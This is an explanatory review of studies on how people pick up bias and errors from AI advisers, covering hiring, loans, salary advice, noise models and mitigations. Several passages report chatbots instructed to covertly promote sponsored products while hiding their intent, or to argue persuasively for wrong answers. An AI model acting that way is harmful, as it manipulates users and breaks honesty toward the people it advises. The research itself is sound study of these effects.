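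Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it did not. With no explanation, they agreed about 73 percent of the time. A contradiction therefore roughly canceled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but people still accepted the wrong answer most of the time.

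The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, which may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Each contradictory explanation also contained the facts needed to correct the answer, so a careful reader could have found the error without concluding anything about Theta's reliability. Because none of the right answers contained a contradiction, the experiment could not test whether contradictions also make people less likely to follow good advice.

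A follow-up experiment with 604 people varied correctness and consistency separately. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that people agreed with 85 percent of consistent responses and 62 percent of inconsistent ones. Whether the response was correct had no reliable effect on agreement. Both percentages include right and wrong answers, so the 23-point drop probably includes some correct advice that people rejected. On questions they knew little about, participants seem to have judged the advice by its coherence, which does not protect them from an adviser that is coherent but biased.

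Readers can also miss a contradiction within a single argument. In one example from *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a chatbot's argument for measures that limit individual freedom ended with a promise not to sacrifice that freedom, and no evaluator noticed.

Contradictions between separate answers are even harder to notice. A doctor who asked the same model twice about one of Landon and colleagues' hospital cases would still have seen no contradiction three times out of four.

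### Recommendations that favor one group

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racial bias in hiring recommendations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

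The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, while the severely biased AI recommended candidates from only one group. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 rounds. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | Recommendations favoring White candidates | Choices favoring White candidates |
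|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and followed the severe bias about 90 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that people pass on an adviser's bias, but not that they amplify it, since their choices were never significantly more biased than the recommendations. The experiment can't isolate the effect of variability, because the moderate and severe conditions differed in both the size and the consistency of the bias.

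The results do not show how many participants noticed the racial pattern. Each person saw recommendations for only three jobs, one of them neutral, and the researchers had told them the study was about efficiency and agreement between AI and people. Because the candidates were about equally qualified, anyone who had not seen the pattern could also reasonably use the recommendation as a tie-breaker.

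Doubting the AI only partly protected people from its influence. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6 percent less likely to favor White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by an average of 4 percent when it matched racial stereotypes and 49.3 percent when it contradicted them. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that people's opinion of an adviser doesn't reliably indicate how much it influences them.

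Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked people whether they had noticed a bias. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to promote the sponsored books, 61 percent of its users chose one, compared with 22 percent of people using a search engine that ranked those books higher. Only 22 percent of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 41 percent chose a sponsored book and 15 percent reported noticing a bias.

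People who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. However, they had only one shopping session to go on, and the sponsored books were chosen at random, so there was no favored author or publisher to spot. The main clue was probably the way the chatbot described the books, and a salary figure that is slightly too low offers no similar clue.

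People who see a difference between groups may not regard it as bias. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) showed participants how the simulated behavior of AI agents differed by demographic group. Participants tended to flag differences that seemed implausible and dismiss those that seemed realistic. Eight used a stereotype to defend a difference, and seven rejected a difference because it contradicted a stereotype. People may therefore be least likely to complain about biases that match common stereotypes.

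### How randomness hides a bias

Suppose a chatbot approves loans for 50 percent of one group and 55 percent of another, though the two are equally creditworthy. Someone who counts approvals needs roughly this many cases to detect the gap:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that exists, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For rates of 50 and 55 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases per group. Smaller gaps need far more cases:

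| Approval rates | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 60% | about 380 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |

Most users see far fewer cases than they would need to detect the bias. A loan officer who saw 20 applications from each group would have about a 6 percent chance of finding a statistically significant gap, barely more than the false-alarm rate. In nearly a third of such samples, the group that the chatbot favors would have fewer approvals than the other.

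Numerical advice has the same problem. The gender gaps that Born and colleagues found in salary advice ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting the smallest gap with the same power would take about 800 answers per gender, and detecting the largest would take about 50. Real candidates also differ in experience and qualifications, so a manager would usually need more answers.

With a perfectly consistent chatbot, a user can test for bias by changing one detail and asking again. If only the name on a file changes and the verdict changes too, the name must have made the difference. Consistency would not help a user who only counts approvals, because applicants differ. That user would still need about 1,560 cases per group to distinguish approval rates of 50 and 55 percent.

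A single name swap can expose the problem, but only if the user picks a file on which the name matters. If it matters on 5 files out of 100, one swap has a 5 percent chance of revealing the problem, and 32 swaps have about an 80 percent chance. That is far fewer than the 3,120 cases needed to compare approval rates.

If the chatbot instead decides each file at random, with a 50 percent chance of approval under one name and 55 percent under the other, swapping the name once reveals almost nothing. The two decisions would differ 50 percent of the time, but two decisions on an unchanged file would differ about as often, to within half a percentage point. The bias is as large as before, but the quickest way to find it no longer works.

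### Repeated errors

People who use an adviser for a long time might learn from its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

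The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in that last conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. The rates are lower in the third experiment because its last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Even so, nearly half the people without feedback gave up a correct answer to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times.

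People without feedback noticed errors to some extent. In the second experiment's first four conversations, which covered questions that participants felt sure about, they sided with the always-right adviser in 83 percent of disagreements and with the always-wrong one in 53 percent. They also rated how often the adviser was mistaken on a seven-point scale, giving the always-wrong adviser a 4.0 and the always-right one a 3.0. But the adviser that was wrong half the time also got a 4.0, so participants could not tell occasional errors from constant ones. On the final question, which they felt unsure about, their suspicions did not change what they did.

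The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so ordinary advisers may be less convincing when they are wrong. But bias may be harder to detect than the errors in these experiments, because feedback often doesn't reveal it. If a manager offers $94,000 for a job that should pay $100,000 and the candidate accepts, the manager may never learn that the offer was too low.

Even people who know an AI's error rate may respond only mildly to it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which paid $0.50 if the tool produced the right diagram. Bids averaged $0.27 after a 10 percent error rate, $0.24 after 30 percent and $0.21 after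 50 percent.

Someone who expected the same error rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Those bids fall by 20 cents, but actual bids fell by only 6. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so. Bids also did not depend detectably on whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams. A bias is a pattern of errors, and participants responded to the number of errors but not clearly to their pattern.

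People report different reactions to chatbot errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 percent of participants said encountering false information from a chatbot had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a minor drop and 31 percent a significant loss. Some people notice an error and tolerate it. One participant in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) had to make an investor presentation herself after her chatbot failed, but kept using it because she felt it had improved her life.

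### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who doubts both the advice and their own knowledge can decline to answer, which keeps the adviser's error out of the decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people rarely decline when AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers picked details that a language model was likely to get wrong, and the model they used nearly always got them wrong.

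In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Even when the advice appeared automatically and people did not have to ask for it, the share of declined questions fell from 35 to 1 percent.

In the experiments that measured correctness and did not pay for accuracy, people answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 percent with it. The AI must therefore have led people to wrong answers on some questions they would have got right by themselves. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

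People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In the third numbered study, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and every question included a reminder of this. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined to answer 8 percent of the questions instead of 2 percent. Under the same rules, people without AI declined to answer 41 percent.

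These experiments cannot show what happens with an adviser that is usually right, since answering is then often the better choice.

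## Can variation weaken bias, and is a consistent biased adviser worse?

A chatbot that always recommends $94,000 for a job with a market rate of $100,000 leads every employer who follows it to set pay $6,000 too low. If its answers scatter around $94,000 instead, some employers get a figure close to the market rate. Inconsistent answers may also make people trust the chatbot less and absorb its bias more slowly. If so, a consistent biased adviser does more harm than a variable one with the same bias.

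### Do people learn a steady bias faster?

Glickman and Sharot (2024) argue in *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* that AI answers have a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that any pattern in them stands out clearly from random scatter. People should therefore pick up the pattern faster than they would from other people, even when it is a bias. The main evidence comes from their own experiments, which had 1,401 participants in all.

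In the faces experiment, the researchers trained the AI, a neural network, on 5,000 judgments by 50 people. Those people answered "more sad" 3 percentage points too often, and the network did so 15 points too often. The network was right about as often as the people (66 percent compared with 63), but more of its errors were happy arrays called sad. The figures imply that it called 49 percent of the happy arrays sad, compared with 40 percent for the people.

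The 50 people who then worked with the network classified an average of 56.3 percent of arrays as more sad, up from 49.9 percent beforehand, and their bias grew over time. Bias did not grow in the group that saw other people's answers. Glickman and Sharot also misled two groups about the source of the answers, telling one that the AI's answers came from a person and the other that people's answers came from an AI.

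| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched when the answer disagreed | Called "more sad", first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Both the source of the answers and its label affected how biased participants became. But the AI's answers were about three times as biased as the human answers, and relative to the size of that bias, the two sources had similar effects. When participants believed they were working with an AI, their judgments shifted from baseline by an average of 42 percent of the bias in the AI's answers and 52 percent of the bias in the human answers. When they believed they were working with a person, the averages were 25 percent for the AI's answers and 18 percent for the human answers.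 These ratios are rough because each group had only 50 people, but they show no sign that a less noisy source passes on more of its bias.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right on a screen, first alone and then for 30 trials with each of three algorithms.

| Algorithm | Its answers | Participants' average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.6 points |
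| Accurate | Always right | +1.3 points |
| Noisy | Right on average, with a standard deviation of about 28 points | +1.2 points |
| Biased | 0 to 49 points too high, 25 on average | +2.7 points |

The noisy algorithm, whose errors had no consistent direction, and the biased algorithm both missed by about 25 points on average, but only the biased one made participants significantly more biased. Participants took on only about 8 percent of its bias, and another 50 people who worked with it for five blocks ended up about 5 points too high.

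This experiment doesn't show whether variability weakens a bias, because the biased algorithm's answers varied too and the noisy algorithm was unbiased. Participants also had to decide how much weight to give each answer before seeing it. They could not accept only the answers they liked or ask again, so the design excludes two of the main ways variability could amplify a bias.

In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot used AI output that varied visibly. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the images showed White men. Fifty people then viewed three of these images at a time, 100 times. They picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 32.4 percent of the time before viewing the images and 38.2 percent of the time afterwards. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns barely changed. People can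 therefore pick up a bias from varied output, but the experiment doesn't show whether more uniform images would have had a larger effect.

In theory, noise need not slow this kind of learning at all. Suppose that each answer moves a person's own bias a fixed fraction α of the way toward the adviser's latest error. If those errors average B, a person who starts with no bias will, after n answers, have an average bias of

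B × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

With a lean of 10 points and α = 0.05, people's average bias reaches 7.9 points after 30 answers, however much the answers vary. Noise makes some people more biased than others but doesn't change the average. It slows learning only if people lower α when an adviser seems erratic. The earlier experiment on bids for an AI tool suggests that such adjustments may be small, since bids fell much less than the tool's rising error rate justified.

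### When noise becomes a consistent bias

Glickman and Sharot also found that noise can create a bias before anyone receives advice. They trained the same kind of network on four sets of labels, which are the answers a network learns to reproduce.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
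| Correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgments | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight excess of "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

A lean of 50 points means that the network classified every array as more sad. Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the best guess for any array is the more common label, which matches 53 percent of the labels. The noise was in the training data, and the resulting adviser was perfectly consistent. Noise can produce model bias this way, but this result does not show whether variable advice affects people more than consistent advice.

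Noise in past decisions can also help an algorithm overcome human bias, according to a formal model in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*. Inconsistent decision-makers occasionally choose an option they would normally reject, which works like an unplanned experiment. In the model, the larger the bias, the less noise it takes to overcome it. Glickman and Sharot's network could not correct bias this way, because it was trained only to copy people's judgments, with no data on how their choices turned out.

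A language model can also turn a chance event into a fixed preference within one conversation. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a standard learning task called a two-armed bandit. The goal was to collect as much gold as possible by choosing between Planet X and Planet Y 100 times, with the results of earlier choices shown to the model. The researchers ran the task 200 times for each model and setting.

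When both planets gave a reward 25 percent of the time, neither was the better choice. The models nearly always started with X, and then tended to settle on one planet. In 90 to 97 percent of runs at a temperature of zero, they chose the same planet at least 80 percent of the time. Extra randomness did not remove this pattern. At a temperature of 2, DeepSeek still stayed with the same planet after about 85 percent of its failures.

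The preferred planet varied. At one setting with a temperature of 1, DeepSeek chose each planet half the time on average across the 200 runs. An auditor who averaged over conversations would find no bias there, even though many users would get advice that strongly favored one planet.

Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these choices. In that model, the rigidity comes from slow learning and almost deterministic choice, though the estimates of determinism were at the highest value the researchers had allowed, so they may partly reflect that limit. Sticking to one planet didn't reduce rewards when both were equally rewarding. When one planet gave a reward 75 percent of the time, the AI models usually settled on it. With their best settings, they earned about 73 to 74 rewards per 100 tries, close to the 75 expected from always choosing that planet. No people took part, so the study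 doesn't show whether users adopt such preferences.

### A simulation in which noise helps

*When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) presents the most explicit case for noise. It uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individuals who follow simple rules. Four officials, who could be police officers, wander among 1,000 residents, 900 of whom are guilty, and decide whether to detain each one they meet.

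At each encounter, an official starts with a belief z, between 0 and 1, that the resident is guilty. Advice then changes the belief to

new belief = z^β + ε

and the official detains the resident if the new belief is at least 0.5. The exponent β is the adviser's bias. A value below 1 pushes officials toward detention, and a value above 1 pushes them toward release. The noise ε is a random number between −c and c, and the new belief cannot go below 0 or above 1. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied assume that an algorithm's advice has no noise (c = 0) and that a human colleague's does (c = 0.25 or 0.5).

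If the starting beliefs and the noise are spread evenly over their ranges, the rule produces these detention rates:

| Bias in the advice | No noise | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25, strong push toward detention | 94% | 91% | 80% |
| β = 0.5, moderate push toward detention | 75% | 73% | 67% |
| β = 1, neutral | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 2, push toward release | 29% | 30% | 33% |

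Noise brings every biased rate closer to the neutral 50 percent, and it also weakened bias in the full simulation. Noisier advice did not make the number of detentions vary more between runs, because the noise averaged out over many encounters. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied conclude that noise can be desirable, and they recommend noisier human advice where nobody can test an algorithm adequately.

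In the formula, noise pushes detention rates toward 50 percent whatever the officials believed, although the paper describes them as reverting to their prior beliefs. An official who starts with a belief of 0.25 and receives neutral advice never detains anyone if there is no noise, but detains people 25 percent of the time if c is 0.5, so noise has moved that official away from the prior belief. In the runs where most officials were hesitant or aggressive, noise likewise moved their behavior toward that of undecided officials.

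The softening also does not make decisions more accurate in general. In the model, the officials' beliefs are unrelated to who is guilty, so accuracy depends on how many people they detain. With 90 percent of residents guilty and a strong push toward detention, full noise lowers the share of correct decisions from 85 to 74 percent. If only 10 percent were guilty, it would raise that share from 15 to 26 percent.

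When half the officials tended to believe in guilt and half in innocence, with average beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25, a push toward detention changed their decisions but a push toward release had almost no effect. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied compare this to the behavior of polarized voters, but the asymmetry may come largely from how the formula transforms these average beliefs. The strongest push toward release (β = 2) lowers a belief of 0.75 to 0.56, which is still above the cut-off, while a weaker push toward detention (β = 0.5) is enough to raise a belief of 0.25 to the cut-off of 0.5.

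The simulated officials can't notice that advice is erratic, lose trust in it or ask again. The model therefore shows how noise would affect people who update by this formula, but it gives no evidence that anyone does. Its contrast between noiseless algorithms and noisy humans also fits chatbots poorly. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied partly acknowledge this when they note that modern AI systems can be non-deterministic. The noisy columns may better describe a chatbot whose answers vary.

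### Precise predictions and biased evaluators

Noise can protect individuals even when it does nothing for the average. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, models a lender whose software is unbiased but whose loan officers are not. The software predicts each applicant's risk of default as the true risk Y plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. The officer adds a penalty μ to the predicted risk of minority applicants and refuses anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off λ. For two applicants with the same true risk, the white applicant's chance of approval is higher by

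Φ((λ − Y)/σ) − Φ((λ − μ − Y)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than x standard deviations above its center. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, the difference in percentage points is:

| True risk | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.05 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 20 | 38 | 68 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 9 | 2 | almost 0 | 0 |

Minority applicants with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5 lose the most from precise predictions. Without noise, the officer would refuse all of them and approve every white applicant with the same risk. Noise gives some of them a prediction low enough to pass despite the penalty, and Khan describes these applicants as "saved by randomness". Low-risk applicants benefit from precision, because noise no longer pushes them close to the cut-off, where the penalty can change the decision.

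Total discrimination can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many applicants are near the cut-off. Suppose true risks follow a bell curve centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of one-sixth, as in one of Khan's examples. Reducing σ from 0.25 to zero then widens the gap in refusals from 13 to 23 percentage points if the cut-off is 0.5, but narrows it from 6.7 to 2.8 points if the cut-off is 0.9.

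In Khan's model the officer is biased, but the arithmetic would be the same if the software added the penalty and a neutral officer applied the cut-off. A consistent biased adviser would then be worse than a variable one for applicants just below the cut-off, and often better for those further away. Khan assumes that the officer's penalty stays the same when the predictions become more precise, so he limits the argument to the short run.

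Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, let the evaluator adjust. Their evaluator starts with a belief about how much two groups differ, sees a prediction based on data about the relevant group, and gives it more weight the more precise it is. On average, the gap in the evaluator's final judgments is

final gap = w × gap believed beforehand + (1 − w) × gap in the data, where w = v / (v + τ²)

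Here v is the variance of the prediction's error, and τ² measures how unsure the evaluator was to begin with. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 10-point gap between groups that are really equal. If v is a quarter of τ², w is 0.2 and the final gap is 2 points. If v is four times τ², w is 0.8 and the final gap is 8 points. A noisier prediction makes people rely more on group stereotypes because it gives them less reason to abandon what they already believed.

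The same formula can describe a biased adviser if the gap in its advice replaces the gap in the data. Suppose the adviser's answers show a 6-point gap between equal groups, and two people correctly weight the answers by their precision.

| Gap the person believed in beforehand | Final gap with precise advice (w = 0.2) | Final gap with noisy advice (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.8 points | 1.2 points |
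| 10 points | 6.8 points | 9.2 points |

The noisy adviser is much less harmful for the person who started without a bias. For the person who was already more biased than the adviser, noise amplifies the bias by both earlier definitions, because the person's bias after noisy advice is 9.2 points, more than the adviser's own 6 and more than the 6.8 that precise advice would have produced. Even so, this person ends up slightly less biased than before. So if people do discount noisy advice, whether the consistent adviser is worse depends largely on whether its users start out less biased than it is.

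Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, but it varied what the advice was about, not how noisy it was. 1,241 people predicted test-takers' scores on a math test using an average score for similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants predicted on average that women would do worse. When it was specific to the test-taker's gender, the predicted gender gap was indistinguishable from zero, though women had done better.

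These preliminary results fit the idea that relevant information can displace a mistaken belief. The mistake seems to have come from misjudging how education and age relate to women's scores, and may not have been a simple stereotype. When the researchers compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw the combined average rated the two groups about equally.

### The missing experiment

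No published experiment appears to have tested two advisers with the same average bias but different variability on comparable groups of people. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied call for studies that vary noise and bias together, and Wang and colleagues propose comparing biased advisers with randomized ones. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. Related studies have examined other questions, such as whether people who have worked with a biased AI go on to make the same errors without it (*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*).

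The result of such an experiment is hard to predict, partly because consistency may also help people correct a bias. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that people judge more accurately when an AI fails if its errors follow a simple rule than if they are random. A manager who learns that a chatbot is always $6,000 too low can remove the error by adding $6,000 to every answer. If the chatbot's answers were instead $6,000 too low on average, the same correction would remove the bias but not the variation.

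But people don't always work out which way an adviser leans, even after using it for some time. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users looked for stalled blood vessels in videos with an AI's help. The researchers had tuned some versions of the AI to make more of their errors on videos with stalled vessels, and others to make more on videos with flowing ones. Of the 33 users who had one of these versions, 21 thought it made equally many errors on both kinds of video.

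## What reduces the combined effect, and how can it be tested?

Users who don't know which way an adviser leans cannot correct for it. The organization that provides the adviser can still change the model's answers, how users see them, or how they are turned into a decision. Few studies of these remedies have measured both bias and variability.

### Steadier answers

The simplest way to make advice steadier is to keep the model, wording and settings the same. In *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. With everything held constant and the temperature at zero, two runs disagreed on an average of 2.8 percent of the questions. When the prompt or output format changed, the results differed from those of the standard set-up on 5.0 to 11.6 percent of the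 questions, though some of that may reflect changes to the model between April and September.

Steadier answers did not remove the errors that all the set-ups shared. On 191 questions, or 16 percent, all eight set-ups chose the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Some of these disagreements may be the coders' mistakes, but rerunning the model would not show which.

Users can't always fix the settings either. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation says the model ignores any temperature the user sets, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same about Claude 5 Sonnet. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed controls only the sampling, so server load can still change an answer. *GYROval* (2026) reports that making output fully repeatable cuts the work a server can do by about 33 percent.

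Lowering the temperature can also change the bias. For one-word answers, a temperature of zero selects the most likely answer, as a vote over very many answers would. In the earlier loan example with approval rates of 45 and 55 percent, the chatbot would then reject everyone in the first group and approve everyone in the second. Averaging numerical answers, by contrast, would not change the bias.

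In one simulation, lowering the model's temperature reduced both its variability and its bias. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had the small model Mistral-7B play eight countries in a 14-day crisis. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran each version of the simulation ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
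|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Scores ranged from about 1 to 12 at a temperature of 1, and from about 1 to 5 at 0.01. The de-escalation instruction also reduced the spread. The average and spread may have fallen together because the scale is lopsided, so occasional extreme actions raise both. A model whose most common choice is extreme could respond differently. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear weapon in 93 percent of Touchent's English-language runs of the even contest, so a lower temperature might make it launch even more often.

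Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better advice. The simulation also had no human decision-makers.

Making a model's output less random does not reduce the variation that comes from what users tell it. When Bakshi and colleagues repeated part of their financial audit at a temperature of zero, changing a client's answer about risk still moved the recommended share of stocks by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, about as much as before.

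### Changing how people see the advice

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 experiment that tested whether people follow biased advice less when it describes a risk instead of recommending an action. The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, and randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were supposed to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

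Some participants saw advice from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice appeared either as a recommendation to call the police or as a flag for risk of violence. The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that participants called the police. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means the odds were 50 percent higher.

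| Participants | Comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Black men and white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim men and men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others | Black men and white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others | Muslim men and men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced significant differences. But the experiment can't rule out that flags passed on some of the bias, because the margin of error for clinicians' decisions about Black men extends to 1.65.

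Unbiased advice also had less influence when it was given as a flag rather than a recommendation. An unbiased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while an unbiased flag multiplied them by 1.57. For the other participants, the figures were 2.87 and 1.18, though the 1.18 could be due to chance. Part of the protection may therefore come from people paying less attention to flags, which is a drawback when the adviser is usually right.

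Warnings are easier to add than a new format, but the evidence for them is mixed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI was wrong about every sample of one type and right about all the others, so its bias was perfectly consistent. After 60 samples with the AI, participants classified 25 more without it. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

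| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

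In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message reduced errors in the second half of the AI stage, and no other difference between groups was significant. The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly at either stage. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still helped after the AI was off, because only the unwarned group remained significantly worse than people who had never had an AI. A significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups would have been stronger evidence.

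An accurate idea of the AI's error rate may not be enough to keep people from following its errors. In the first experiment, participants who received no accuracy information estimated that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time, close to the true 17 percent, yet they followed its errors most often. The warnings did not reduce accuracy on samples where the AI was right. But people could classify most of those samples without help, so the experiments had little chance of detecting harm from ignoring good advice.

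The adviser could also stay silent in some cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group received no AI advice on two of the first six decisions, while the other received advice on all six. Both groups received advice on the last two.

Among people who rated their financial skills highly, the silences raised acceptance of the later advice from 38.2 to 53.3 percent. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, which could be due to chance. The advice was always sound and the silences were random, so the experiment did not test whether abstaining removes bias. If the remaining advice were biased, the confident users would accept it more often, and more of the bias would affect their decisions.

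A real adviser could abstain whenever its repeated answers disagree. Yorke found that keeping only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed raised the standard set-up's accuracy from 69.6 to 79.0 percent. But this filter kept all 191 questions on which the set-ups agreed with each other and disagreed with the human coders, and their share of the total rose from 16 to 21 percent. The filter also removed half of the questions about public lands. A similar rule in lending could leave one group of applicants without advice more often than another.

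### Combining independent judgments

An organization can collect people's judgments without showing them the AI's advice, then combine their judgments with the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one way to do this, the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

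The researchers tested the procedure in a simulation, not live, using over 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. They compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

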